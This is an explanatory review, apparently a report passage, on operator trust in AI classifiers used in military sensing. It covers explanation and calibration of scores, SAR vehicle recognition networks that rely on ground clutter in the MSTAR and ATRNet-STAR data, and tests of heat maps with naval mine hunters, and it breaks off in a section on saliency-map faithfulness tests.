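In one story, a junior watchstander on an aircraft carrier off the coast of Virginia reported a dangerous airborne threat to the tactical action officer, who nearly sent the crew to battle stations. The officer then realized that the threat couldn't be there, given the ship's location and other intelligence. The watchstander did not know that the software automatically gave each track the most dangerous identity it could not rule out.

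So the label meant "we can't exclude this", but the watchstander read it as "this is what it is". As with Patriot, a simple rule produced the label, and the operator didn't know the rule. One sentence of training might have prevented the mistake. A list of the other possible identities would also have helped, even after the training had been forgotten.

The officer lost trust in the watchstander, the supervisor and their whole section, and also had reason to doubt the software. The section needed nearly half a deployment of correct calls to regain the officer's trust. An unexplained label can therefore lead others to distrust the people who pass it on. Dorton and Harper point out that an officer who has lost trust in this way might hesitate over a real threat.

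Dorton and Harper started with about a dozen factors that earlier research had linked to trust. These include a system's reputation, usability, predictability, security, usefulness and reliability, as well as its errors and false alarms. They also include whether the system's goals match the user's, and whether people can understand it, can try it before adopting it, or fear losing their jobs to it. Dorton and Harper asked each participant to describe an event that had made them gain or lose trust in an AI tool, then recorded which factors appeared in each story. Their early findings cover nine stories.

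| Factor | Stories of gaining trust (4) | Stories of losing trust (5) |
|---|---|---|
| Understandability, explainability or feedback | 3 | 5 |
| Utility | 3 | 3 |
| Reputation | 2 | 0 |
| Errors and false alarms | 0 | 3 |
| Predictability | 0 | 0 |

The stories show what poor understanding did in practice. A ship's captain could not tell whether it was safe to override a tool's navigation recommendations. Search and rescue planners couldn't find the errors in a mapping product because they did not understand the theory behind it. By contrast, a signals intelligence collector had learned that a system was good at pointing out signals worth examining but poor at classifying them. The collector used it only for the first job and was happy with it. This selective reliance is close to what Lee and See mean by specificity.

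Nine stories can't show how often any of this happens. People remember striking incidents and may work out the causes afterward. The leading category also combines three different things: understanding, explanation and feedback. The study measured whether trust rose or fell, but not whether it reached the right level. And the signals collector understood the system's general strengths and weaknesses, which good training could teach without any explanation of individual outputs.

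Dorton and Harper end by asking why people should accept an answer from a machine that they would not accept from an analyst. If a commander asked an analyst how they had reached a finding and the analyst answered only ".79", the commander would probably not act on it. This is a fair criticism of a number given without reasons, but such a number can still be very useful to someone who has their own evidence to combine with it.

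### Two detectors in series

In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) argue that what matters is the combined accuracy of the human and the machine, because the human makes the final decision. They give a mathematical argument in reply to the common claim that a more interpretable model has to be less accurate.

In this analysis, the machine and the human are detectors in series. The machine calculates a likelihood ratio from its own data, which is how many times more probable the data are if a target is present than if it is absent. It then sends the human a simplified message. The human combines the message with separate evidence and decides. A black box can send only two messages, "target" and "no target", while an interpretable model can send three or more.

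The mine detector shows why the number of messages matters. It raises an alarm on 90 percent of mines and 5 percent of other objects, so a bare "target" has a likelihood ratio of 90/5 = 18. If the odds of a mine start out even and the operator's own evidence counts against one, with a likelihood ratio of 1/4, the combined odds are 18 × 1/4 = 4.5 to 1 in favor of a mine. The operator should accept the alarm.

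But 18 is an average over strong and weak alarms. Perhaps the strong ones cover 87 percent of mines and 3 percent of other objects, for a likelihood ratio of 29. The weak ones would then cover the remaining 3 percent of mines and 2 percent of other objects, for a ratio of 1.5. If the machine had shown that this alarm was weak, instead of showing only "target", the combined odds would have been 1.5 × 1/4 = 0.375 to 1, and the operator should have rejected it.

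Suppose there are 500 mines and 500 other objects, and the operator's own evidence is correct 80 percent of the time. An ideal operator who sees only "target" or "no target" makes about 75 errors. One who can also tell strong alarms from weak ones makes about 70. The improvement is small because the operator's evidence contradicts a weak alarm for only a few contacts. Grading alarms would help more with a detector that had more borderline cases.

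Varshney and colleagues prove the general result with a quantity called Chernoff information, which measures how quickly an ideal decision-maker's error rate falls as independent observations accumulate. It depends on the sum of p₁^(1 − λ) × p₀^λ over all the messages the machine can send, where p₁ and p₀ are a message's probabilities with and without a target present, and λ is the value between 0 and 1 that makes the sum smallest. The smaller that sum, the greater the information.

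Merging two messages into one makes the total larger for every λ, unless both messages had the same likelihood ratio. With λ at one half, for example, the mine detector's total is about 0.52 with a bare alarm and 0.49 with strong and weak alarms. The human's independent evidence, even if it is very noisy or just a hunch, multiplies both totals by the same factor, so it does not change which is smaller.

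Varshney and colleagues acknowledge that their proof has a gap concerning explanation. They call a model "interpretable" if it sends more than two messages. A black box that displayed its score as "low", "medium" or "high" would qualify, although nobody could say how it had reached that score. They prove that graded output is valuable, but a calibrated score could provide such output without any explanation.

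### What a score has to mean

Engineers can check a score's calibration by taking past contacts whose identity they know, grouping them by score, and counting the targets in each group. Of the contacts that scored 0.8, about 80 percent should be targets.

A score that is calibrated in one place can be badly wrong in another. In the developers' test with equal numbers of mines and rocks, the correct score for an alarm with no other information is 0.95. At sea, with 10 mines in 1,000 contacts, it is 0.15. The likelihood ratio is 18 in both cases because it doesn't depend on how common mines are. A display could therefore show the likelihood ratio and leave the operator to allow for the base rate, or show a probability that already includes it. Either way, somebody has to estimate how many mines to expect. If the seabed or the water differs enough from the training data to change the error rates,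 the likelihood ratio will be wrong too.

A useful score has to be calibrated and also separate the mines from the rocks. A detector that gave every one of the 1,000 contacts a score of 0.01 would be perfectly calibrated but would help nobody.

A wrong confidence score can do harm because people respond to stated confidence. In *The Effects of Automation Expertise, System Confidence, and Image Quality* (Spain, 2009), participants viewed simulated radar images with an aid that stated a confidence of 25, 50 or 75 percent. They made more false alarms when the stated confidence was higher. If a network is overconfident in unfamiliar waters, the same tendency would lead operators to accept more of its mistakes.

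There is little comparable evidence from sonar. *An underwater passive acoustic serious game to research empathetic artificial intelligence*, by Facino, Vladescu and colleagues, describes a sonar game that researchers from the University of Bath and Thales built to study operators' trust. Its AI assistant suggests what each sound is, with a confidence level that the designers set in advance. That confidence can fall when two sources cross, as a good score should when their sounds mix. But the assistant already has access to the right answers, and its designers weaken it on purpose. A real network's score might stay high even when two ships' sounds mixed.

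Facino and colleagues plan an experiment with at least 60 people to compare no AI, a neutral AI, and an AI that adapts its support to the player's emotional and mental state. The prototype's interface is aimed at university participants, so the results may not carry over directly to naval crews.

### Whether people use the score

Varshney and colleagues' theory assumes an ideal human who weighs every message correctly. Bartlett and McCarley's three experiments in 2017 suggest that real people fall well short of this. Participants judged whether blue or orange dots were more common in an image, which was hard because the split was only 52 percent to 48. On some trials they had help from an aid that they knew was right 93 percent of the time.

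In two of the experiments, the aid gave a color and a number for the strength of its evidence, such as "Orange 2.14". Participants knew that higher numbers meant the aid was more likely to be right. In the other experiment, the aid gave only the color. After every trial, participants learned whether they were right, which is far better feedback than a sonar operator gets.

Participants were right about 84 percent of the time alone and about 90 percent with the aid. They would have scored 93 percent by simply copying the aid, and about 97 percent by combining its judgments with their own in the statistically ideal way. Surprisingly, participants who saw the strength of the evidence did no better than those who saw only a color. They appear to have gained nothing from the extra information, although Varshney and colleagues prove that it is valuable.

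Bartlett and McCarley compared the results with several models of how people might combine their own judgment with an aid's. Two models fitted about equally well. In one, people who disagree with the aid defer to it a fixed share of the time, however sure they are of their own answer. In the other, which Bartlett and McCarley find more plausible, people lower their threshold for answering "orange" when the aid says orange and raise it when the aid says blue. They moved it only about half as far as they should have. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this a "sluggish" strategy and notes that earlier research also points to it.

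Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants were saving effort, because reading and remembering a number on every trial takes work. The difficulty of the mathematics probably doesn't explain the result, since giving equal weight to their own evidence and the aid's would have brought participants close to the ideal. They could also have used a simple rule, such as siding with the aid when its number was high and with themselves when it was low.

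A score such as "2.14" may mean nothing to most people. Bartlett and McCarley (2019), in *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence*, tested whether the format matters by presenting the strength of the evidence as a raw value, a likelihood ratio, a confidence rating, words, or words with a visual display. Performance was similar in every format and still close to that of the least efficient models. This casts doubt on the idea that operators need only a well-designed score, since the likelihood ratio is exactly what the theory says they should receive.

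A more reliable aid still helps. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, Bartlett and McCarley found that aids that were 85 or 96 percent reliable improved people's ability to tell the two cases apart, while one that was 60 percent reliable did not.

The evidence against graded output is not conclusive either. Bartlett and McCarley list several older studies in which people did better with graded alarms than with a plain yes or no, including one from 1988 with four levels of urgency. They also list others that found no benefit. The participants in their own 2017 study were mostly young adults from a university, who judged colored dots for 45 minutes. A sonar operator who has worked with one classifier for months may learn which scores to take seriously, provided the operator is told what the contacts turned out to be.

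### What a reason adds to a score

A reason can indicate how much the machine's evidence overlaps with the human's, which even a perfectly calibrated score cannot. Varshney and colleagues assume that the two sets of evidence are independent once the true answer is fixed, but they accept that in practice the overlap may be heavy. They conjecture that their main conclusion would still hold in that case. Even if it does, the human would need to know how much overlap there is.

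Operators risk counting the same evidence twice, as with the missing IFF reply in the Patriot case. Suppose a sonar operator hears a propeller rhythm that is four times as likely to come from a warship as from a merchant ship, and the classifier then reports "warship" with a likelihood ratio of 18. Multiplying the two gives 72, but if the classifier relied on the same rhythm, the right figure is closer to 18. An explanation that listed the rhythm as the classifier's main evidence would let the operator see the overlap.

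Seeing the reasons for a classification also lets an operator reject evidence that is wrong, such as a line from the submarine's own machinery, however high the score. Varshney and colleagues note that their model leaves out this kind of benefit, including the chance to examine errors in particular features and errors that arise when conditions differ from the training data. A calibrated score protects against such errors only on average, and only while conditions stay the same.

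All of this takes more effort than reading a number, and Bartlett and McCarley's participants seem to have ignored even the number. But a reason may be easier to use than a score, because it can direct the operator to a line on the display and does not require weighing probabilities. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) offers some support for giving people more than a verdict. Making an aid more transparent helped participants use its advice more accurately, but feedback meant to calibrate their trust did not.

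## Radar image classifiers that recognise vehicles partly by the ground around them

A classifier can name nearly every target correctly and still base many of its answers on something other than the target. Researchers have documented this in detail for radar images of military vehicles, where deep classifiers have for years scored close to 99 percent on the standard test, partly by using the ground on which the vehicles stood.

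### The images and the MSTAR test

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) makes images of the ground from an aircraft or satellite, even at night and through cloud. The radar sends out pulses as it moves and combines the echoes it receives along its path, which gives detail that would otherwise require a much larger antenna. Each pixel's brightness shows how strongly that spot reflected the pulses, so a vehicle appears as a cluster of bright points, without color or a complete outline. Belloni, Aouf and colleagues note in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis* that reading such images takes specialized operators, and that an untrained person can't tell one vehicle from another.

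A radar image of a vehicle has three regions. The target is the vehicle. The shadow is the dark area behind it, where the vehicle blocked the radar pulses. Everything else is clutter, the echoes from grass, soil and other surroundings.

Most research on recognizing vehicles in SAR images has used MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition), a set of images that US military research agencies released in the 1990s. In the usual test, a network must distinguish ten vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BTR-70 armored personnel carrier, a truck and a bulldozer. Researchers train it on images taken at a depression angle (the radar's angle below the horizontal) of 17 degrees and test it on images taken at 15 degrees.

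Each type of vehicle stood on its own patch of grassland, and the same patch appears in both the training and test images. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, point out that even flat grassland varies in height, density and moisture, which all affect how it reflects radar. A network could therefore do well on the test by recognising the patches, without learning much about vehicles. Researchers call this background correlation. According to Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Schumacher and colleagues showed in 2004 and 2005 that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting the shared ground.

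### Hiding one region at a time

The simplest way to find out what a network uses is to hide part of the image. Belloni and colleagues took a network that recognized 98 percent of the MSTAR test images and blacked out different regions. With the vehicle hidden, the network still got 27 percent right, compared with 10 percent for guessing. Hiding the ground clutter but leaving the vehicle and its shadow visible lowered accuracy almost as much, to 33 percent.

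The network's reliance on the ground varied widely by vehicle. It recognized 99 percent of the ZSU anti-aircraft guns from the vehicle alone and 4 percent from the ground alone, but only 6 percent of the BTR-70s from the vehicle alone and 70 percent from the ground alone. With whole images, it recognized 99 percent of the guns and all of the BTR-70s. An operator who saw only the whole-image scores could not tell that the ZSU label deserved much more trust than the BTR-70 label.

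Blacking out a region also creates an image unlike any in the training set, and some of the lost accuracy may come from that rather than from the missing information. For example, radar shadows are nearly black, so the network may respond to a blacked-out vehicle as if it were a very large shadow. Belloni and colleagues mention that pulses can bounce between the vehicle and the ground, so the clutter may contain information about the vehicle's height and shape.

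Two measures of how much the ground contributes also differ widely. Hiding the ground lowered this network's accuracy by 65 percentage points, but when given only the ground, the network scored just 13 points above guessing.

### Dividing the score among the regions

Li and colleagues dealt with this by using the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as a fair way to divide the proceeds of a game among cooperating players. Here the players are the three regions, and the proceeds are the network's raw score for the correct vehicle, before the network converts its scores to probabilities. The Shapley value of region i is

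φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (|N| − |S| − 1)! / |N|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

N is the set of all three regions, and the sum runs over every set S of regions that leaves out i, including the empty set. |S| is the number of regions in S, and v(S) is the score when only those regions are visible. The second bracket is what region i adds to the score when the regions in S are already visible. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the regions in S come before i if the regions are revealed one by one in random order.

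The following scores are invented.

| Visible regions | Score for the correct vehicle |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Shadow | 0 |
| Clutter | 2 |
| Target | 4 |
| Clutter and shadow | 2 |
| Target and shadow | 6 |
| Target and clutter | 10 |
| All three | 12 |

There are six possible orders. In two of them the clutter comes first and adds 2. In one it comes after the target alone and adds 10 − 4 = 6. In one it comes after the shadow alone and adds 2 − 0 = 2. In the last two it comes after both and adds 12 − 6 = 6. Its Shapley value is the average:

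φ(clutter) = (2/6 × 2) + (1/6 × 6) + (1/6 × 2) + (2/6 × 6) = 4

The same calculation gives 7 for the target and 1 for the shadow. The three values add up to 12, the score for the whole image, so the clutter's share is 4/12, or 33 percent. The clutter's value would have been 6 if measured only by hiding it, and 2 if measured only by showing it alone.

In this example, the target and clutter score 10 together, but the target alone scores 4 and the clutter alone scores 2. A network that has learned to recognise a particular vehicle on a particular patch of grass might behave like this. Li and colleagues also measured such interactions, and in seven of the eight networks they tested, the strongest was between the target and the clutter.

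### The ground's share in eight networks

Their main results are in the table below. The last two columns come from a second experiment, in which they changed the brightness of the ground in the training images.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clutter's share | Test accuracy | Clutter's share after the change | Test accuracy after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-ConvNet | 0.3 | 36% | 95.7% | 7% | 90.3% |
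| AM-CNN | 2.6 | 27% | 97.2% | 11% | 90.5% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4.0 | 31% | 92.8% | 24% | 77.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 6.5 | 33% | 93.1% | 24% | 83.1% |
| MVGGNet | 16.8 | 34% | 95.8% | 23% | 90.8% |
| ResNet34 | 21.3 | 39% | 95.8% | 37% | 86.5% |
| ResNet50 | 23.5 | 38% | 98.0% | 36% | 93.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 27.8 | 50% | 98.2% | 45% | 95.2% |

In the first experiment, the clutter contributed more than the vehicle in four of the eight networks. A network's accuracy did not indicate how much it relied on clutter. AM-CNN and ConvNeXt-Tiny were one percentage point apart in accuracy, but the clutter's share was 27 percent in one and 50 percent in the other. In A-ConvNet, the vehicle's Shapley value was negative for four of the ten vehicle types, which means that revealing the vehicle lowered the score for the correct answer, on average, for those types.

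Li and colleagues suspected that brightness was one of the cues. They calculated the signal-to-clutter ratio, which compares the average brightness of the vehicle with that of the ground:

SCR = 20 × log₁₀(mean target brightness / mean clutter brightness)

The BTR-70 was about three times as bright as its surroundings (9.3 decibels in the training images and 9.4 in the test images), and the ZSU about seven times (16.7 and 17.3). The other eight types fell in between, in practically the same order in both sets. A network could narrow down the type of vehicle from this brightness ratio alone.

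To test the idea, Li and colleagues drew a random new ratio between 11 and 14 decibels for each image and rescaled the brightness of the ground to match. If the new ratio were 12 decibels, the ground in a BTR-70 image that started at 9.3 would be darkened to 73 percent of its original brightness, and the ground in a ZSU image that started at 16.7 would be brightened to 172 percent. After this, a classifier could no longer use the ratio to identify the vehicle.

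The clutter's share fell from 36 to 7 percent in A-ConvNet, which is good evidence that this small network had been using brightness. In ConvNeXt-Tiny it fell only from 50 to 45 percent. Rescaling leaves the texture of the ground intact, and Li and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters can memorize it. But the larger networks also started from weights learned on ordinary photographs, so size was not the only difference.

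Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points in all eight networks. Li and colleagues attribute this to the ground now looking different in training and testing. An engineer choosing between the two versions of A-ConvNet by their test scores would therefore pick the one that relied more on grass.

Geng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Target Recognition in SAR Images by Deep Learning with Training Data Augmentation*, found a similar weakness in a different way. Their network scored 97.2 percent on MSTAR images from a public website. In some of these images, the ground around one vehicle, the BRDM-2, was much brighter than the ground around another. When they tested the network on versions with balanced contrast, its accuracy dropped to 65.3 percent. A network trained on balanced images reached 88.5 percent, so those images still contained enough information to identify most of the vehicles. Balancing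 the contrast changes the vehicle's pixels as well as the ground's, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to the background.

### How exact the shares are

The shares in the table depend on what the researchers put in place of each hidden region. A network needs a value for every pixel, so they have to fill the region with substitute values, called the baseline. Li and colleagues used faint random noise, because black would have looked like shadow.

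Suppose a different filler in the invented example raised the score from 2 to 5 whenever the clutter was visible without the target. The network and its score of 12 for the whole image would stay the same, but the clutter's Shapley value would rise from 4 to 5.5 and its share from 33 to 46 percent. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Manifold-Based Shapley for SAR Recognization Network Explanation*, object more generally that Shapley methods score partial images that don't resemble any real image, and a network's response to those may be weak evidence of how it handles real ones.

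The boundaries between regions are also approximate. They come from 3D models of the vehicles and don't always match the radar image, so some of the vehicle's pixels may count as ground. The software that produced the images also scales the brightness of each one, so a very reflective vehicle can make the grass around it look darker. Some of the information that seems to come from the ground may therefore come from the vehicle.

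So the 36 percent for A-ConvNet is a rough figure. The drop to 7 percent is more informative, because Li and colleagues used the same kind of filler both times and changed only the brightness of the ground.

### Newer images and larger models

MSTAR is small and old, but Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *ATRNet-STAR* that more than half of studies in the field still use it. They criticize its "pseudo-correlation between target and background" and introduce a much larger dataset meant to replace it, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five settings: city, factory, woodland, sandstone and bare soil.

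To test whether the new set has the same problem, Shaya trained separate networks on whole images, on images with a square around the vehicle blanked out, and on images showing only that square. Each network was a ConvNeXt-Small, a larger version of ConvNeXt-Tiny. For the last column of the table, he trained the networks on the sandstone and bare soil scenes and tested them on the other three.

| What the network sees | MSTAR | ATRNet-STAR, same scenes | ATRNet-STAR, new scenes |
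|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 99.1% | 90.8% | 22.8% |
| Ground only | 73.3% | 63.3% | 6.9% |
| Square around the vehicle | 98.5% | 87.3% | 30.8% |
| Guessing | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |

The network still recognises vehicles partly by the ground around them. With the vehicle removed from the image, it chose the correct one of 40 vehicle types 63 percent of the time. Including more scenes did not prevent this, because the standard test divides the images at random, so the same places appear in both training and testing.

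Shaya's method avoids several of the earlier difficulties. He trained his networks on the same kind of partial image used in the test, so the blank areas weren't unfamiliar input. He adjusted the contrast using only the visible pixels, so a bright vehicle couldn't affect how the ground looked. In the MSTAR test, only a strip 16 pixels wide around the edge of the image was left visible, and accuracy was almost the same as with a smaller blank square. This counts against the idea that the useful information is mostly in echoes close to the vehicle.

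However, a network trained only on the ground has to use it, so its score shows that the ground contains enough information to identify vehicles, but not that a network trained on whole images uses that information. The results on the new scenes are better evidence. The networks given only the square scored 8 points higher there than those given the whole image, so the rest of the image must have been misleading the others.

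The background explains only part of the collapse in new scenes, however. On the scenes used for training, networks that saw only the square were 94.7 percent accurate, compared with 96.8 percent for those that saw whole images, but they still lost 64 points when the scene changed. Liu and colleagues describe how buildings and trees hide parts of a vehicle or add their own echoes on top of it, which would change the target region itself. About two thirds of the square is also surroundings, since its sides are 80 pixels long and a typical vehicle fits in a box of 45 by 45 pixels.

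Pretraining on radar images didn't help either. SARATR-X is a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data for later adaptation to particular tasks, and it learned from about 180,000 SAR images. It did about as well as ConvNeXt-Small on whole images from familiar scenes but outperformed it when given only the ground, reaching 79 percent on MSTAR and 68 percent on ATRNet-STAR. Shaya suggests that pretraining may have made SARATR-X good at modeling terrain, but has not tested this.

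Some designs try to separate the vehicle from its surroundings. *Hierarchical Disentanglement-Alignment Network for Robust SAR Vehicle Recognition* (2023) presents HDANet, which learns to outline the vehicle as well as classify it. In Liu and colleagues' benchmark, HDANet scored 89.1 percent in familiar scenes, well below SARATR-X's 96.4. In new scenes it scored 33.6 percent, the best of the ten networks tested, against 19.5 for SARATR-X. The usual test would again favor the network that does worse in unfamiliar places. *IRASNet* (2024) found that HDANet still drew on clutter, and reports that its own method does so less.

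### What an operator can do about it

If a network recognizes a BTR-70 by the patch of grass around it, its label will be correct on the test range and unreliable anywhere else. An operator who saw the network succeed repeatedly during trials would come to trust it because of those results, even though they no longer apply once it is deployed.

A confidence score might not warn operators of this problem, because it could be well calibrated in familiar scenes, where the ground does predict the vehicle. A network could average 97 percent confidence and 97 percent accuracy in those scenes but be right only 23 percent of the time in new ones.

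Surroundings are arguably legitimate evidence when they reflect where vehicles actually go. Human analysts use this kind of context too, since a vehicle on a runway is more likely to be a fuel truck than a tank. The grass in MSTAR, however, reflects only where a test team happened to park each vehicle in the 1990s.

It is therefore reasonable to distrust such a network in a new place, even if its test score is 99 percent, but it would be a mistake to distrust all its labels equally, as the contrast between the ZSU and the BTR-70 in Belloni and colleagues' experiment shows. An operator would need to know which labels depend on the ground. An explanation could help even if the operator couldn't judge the radar signature of a BTR-70, because anyone can understand that grass is not part of a vehicle. Bauer, Gonzalez and colleagues note in *SAR ATR Analysis and Implications for Learning* that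 an odd-looking explanation like this can still be valid.

Some warnings don't require looking inside the network. Shaya also measured accuracy when the radar looked down at an angle missing from the training images. It averaged 57 percent when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39 percent at 30 degrees and 26 percent at 45.

The errors were worse when only some vehicles lacked training images at the new angle. In one experiment, 30 types had training images at both 15 and 60 degrees, while the other ten had them only at 15. When tested on those ten at 60 degrees, the network identified 9 percent correctly and labelled almost all the rest as one of the 30. It had apparently learned that any image taken at 60 degrees must show one of the types in its training images at that angle. It did fairly well on the 30, at 69 percent, so an operator would have some reason to think it could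 handle steep angles.

For this case, Shaya proposes that the system compare the angle of the new image with that of the nearest training image of each candidate vehicle, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The radar already records the angle, and an operator can check it. This rule would not catch a network that relied on the ground, because terrain has no single number like the angle to compare.

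## Heat maps for naval mine hunters

Naval mine hunters are among the few military operators who have tried heat maps in a test. The maps did not improve their classifications, and they made the operators slower. Heat maps seem well suited to operators, who have to judge one image at a time, because software can compute a new map for each prediction and show it beside the image. By contrast, researchers discovered how much radar networks depend on grass by testing them on thousands of images.

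### A bright echo and a dark shadow

A mine-hunting sonar sends sound toward the seabed at a shallow angle and builds an image from the echoes. Natarajan and Nambiar (2024) explain in *Underwater SONAR Image Classification and Analysis using LIME-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that an object on the seabed reflects the sound and appears as a bright spot called the highlight. The object also blocks the sound from reaching the ground behind it, leaving a dark shadow.

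The shadow indicates how tall the object is. Suppose the sonar passes 10 meters above a flat seabed, and an object 45 meters away casts a shadow 5 meters long. The line from the sonar to the far end of the shadow drops 10 meters over a distance of 50 meters. It touches the top of the object 5 meters before its end, so the object is 10 × 5/50 = 1 meter tall.

Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from many positions along its path, so it shows highlights and shadows in finer detail than ordinary side-scan sonar. The operator still has to decide whether each object is a mine, a rock, or debris such as an oil drum. According to *Situation Awareness Information Requirements for Mine-Hunter's Sonar Operators*, a talk listed by the Belgian Royal Military Academy, operators have to examine large areas meticulously, which often puts a heavy mental burden on them.

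Automatic target recognition could take over some of this work, but Richard, Habonneau and colleagues (2024), in *AI Explainability and Acceptance*, report that such algorithms are "still hardly accepted" in mine warfare, even though they perform nearly as well as human experts. They attribute this to complex decision-making that makes the algorithms' predictions hard to understand. Operators may also be reluctant to accept the algorithms because mines are so rare that even a good detector's alarms are mostly false.

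### How Grad-CAM and LIME color an image

Grad-CAM and LIME estimate how much each part of an image influenced the classifier's score for one class, such as "mine", without changing the classifier. Grad-CAM uses values from inside the network, while LIME needs only the network's outputs.

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) is a 2017 method by Selvaraju and colleagues for convolutional networks. These networks slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly its pattern is present at each position. Later layers apply more filters to these grids, so they respond to more complex patterns, which have no names.

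Grad-CAM takes the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. For every number in them, it calculates a gradient, which is how fast the "mine" score would rise if that number increased slightly. It then averages the gradients across each feature map to get one weight per map:

α(k) = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂A(k, i, j)

Here y is the score for "mine", A(k, i, j) is the number at position (i, j) in feature map k, and Z is the number of positions in the map. The heat at each position is the weighted sum of all the feature maps there, with negative results set to zero:

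H(i, j) = max(0, Σ α(k) × A(k, i, j))

Finally, the software enlarges the grid to the size of the image and colors it, using warm colors for high values. The table shows an invented case with two feature maps and four positions.

| Part of the image | Feature map 1 (weight 0.5) | Feature map 2 (weight −0.2) | Weighted sum | Heat shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlight | 4 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Shadow | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
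| Seabed on the left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Seabed on the right | 0 | 3 | −0.6 | 0 |

The seabed on the right counted against the label "mine", but on the heat map it looks the same as a region with no influence. An operator deciding whether to overrule the classifier would want to see that contrary evidence. The heat map's grid is also coarse. ResNet50, a standard network, reduces an image of 224 by 224 pixels to a grid of 7 by 7, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and could contain both a small object and its shadow.

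LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, is a 2016 method by Ribeiro and colleagues. It divides the image into patches of similar neighboring pixels and makes many copies of the image, each with a different random selection of patches hidden. After running the classifier on every copy, it fits a simple formula that predicts the score from which patches are visible:

score ≈ b₀ + b₁z₁ + b₂z₂ + …

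Each z is 1 if its patch is visible and 0 if hidden, and each b is the estimated influence of that patch. The fit gives more weight to copies that closely resemble the original. LIME then highlights the patches with the largest values of b. LIME uses an algorithm to draw the patches, whereas the Shapley calculation for the radar images used three regions chosen in advance. Natarajan and Nambiar tried two such algorithms on sonar images of mines, wrecks, aircraft and fish.

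### The test with mine hunters

Richard and colleagues first used several post-hoc methods to produce heat maps for convolutional networks that classified synthetic aperture sonar images, and compared the results. They then asked operators to classify images with different levels of assistance, ranging from none to a classifier whose output came with a heat map.

The researchers' 2022 conference paper on this work, *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, lists three measures of performance: the probability of classification, the probability of false alarm and the time taken. The researchers also asked operators for their opinions and preferences.

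The heat maps did not improve the operators' classifications, and they increased response times. Half of the operators still found them somewhat useful.

The extra time brought no improvement here, though it would be worthwhile if operators used it to catch the classifier's mistakes. Even a small delay could matter over a whole search. If a map added 10 seconds per contact (an invented figure), 1,000 contacts would take nearly three hours longer. Showing maps only for the 59 or so alarms in the earlier mine example would add about 10 minutes, but the maps would still need to help operators to justify that delay.

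The operators' favorable opinions are evidence that the heat maps seem plausible, but not that they improve decisions. These opinions do matter for acceptance, which was part of the reason for the research. However, operators who accept the classifier without getting better at recognizing its errors could misuse it.

An unchanged average can also hide benefits on some images and harm on others. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, cites a 2019 study by Sayres and colleagues that found this mixture. Müller reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps, as heat maps of this kind are also called. The maps sometimes improved human performance, but they quite commonly had no effect or made it worse, so the mine hunters' result is not unusual.

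Their slower responses may be less typical. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) reports that ordinary heat maps did not change how long people took, compared with no visual explanation. A more elaborate display showed several alternative explanations for each prediction and what happened when parts of the image were removed. With an earlier version of this display, people took 140 percent longer than with no explanation and performed no better, largely because they were matching image patches to the diagram. Adding arrows cut response times by 30 percent and raised accuracy from 66 to 86 percent. People still took 70 percent longer than with no explanation, but they understood the network better.

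### Where the network responds, but not to what

Müller points out that a saliency map can show where the important pixels are but not how the network uses them. As an invented example using LIME, suppose two classifiers give the following scores for "mine" when the highlight and shadow are visible or hidden.

| Visible parts | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Highlight only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
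| Shadow only | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Classifier A adds up separate evidence from the highlight and the shadow, while classifier B responds only when both are present. If LIME gives all four versions equal weight, it calculates the highlight's influence as the average score with the highlight minus the average score without it. This is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for classifier A and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 for classifier B. The shadow's influence is also 0.4 in both cases, so the two classifiers would have identical heat maps.

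Classifier A would give a score of 0.5 to a bright rock whose shadow fell into a hollow and disappeared, while classifier B would give it 0.1. An operator who had seen only the heat maps could not predict this difference.

Even within a single region, a heat map does not show which feature the network used. If the map colors the shadow red, the network may have responded to the shadow's length, its smooth outline or just its darkness. Only some of these are good reasons to suspect a mine. A stated height of one meter would be easier to check, because the operator could measure the shadow and recalculate the height.

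Heat maps may also add little because the highlight and shadow are usually the easiest things to see in the image. A trained mine hunter will look at them anyway, so a map that marks them only repeats what the operator already knows. It also covers part of the image or requires the operator to look at a second one. This is a plausible reason for the slower responses, though Richard and colleagues' results do not establish it.

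A heat map could be more useful when it highlights something unexpected, such as sand ripples well away from the object, because the operator would then have a reason to doubt the label. But heat on the object does not establish that the label is correct, since a classifier can respond to the right object and still mislabel a rock as a mine.

Müller's review found that any benefit people got from using saliency maps to judge images was usually limited to cases where the AI was correct. In some studies, people agreed uncritically with incorrect predictions. Müller also cites a 2023 review by Fok and Weld, who suggested that explanations help only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. Mine hunters can rarely verify a classification from a red patch over an object.

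### Testing whether a map is faithful

All this assumes that the map correctly shows which pixels influenced the prediction. Researchers often check this with deletion and insertion tests, which Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) describe in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*. A deletion test removes pixels from the highest ranked on the map to the lowest and tracks the probability of the predicted class. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly.

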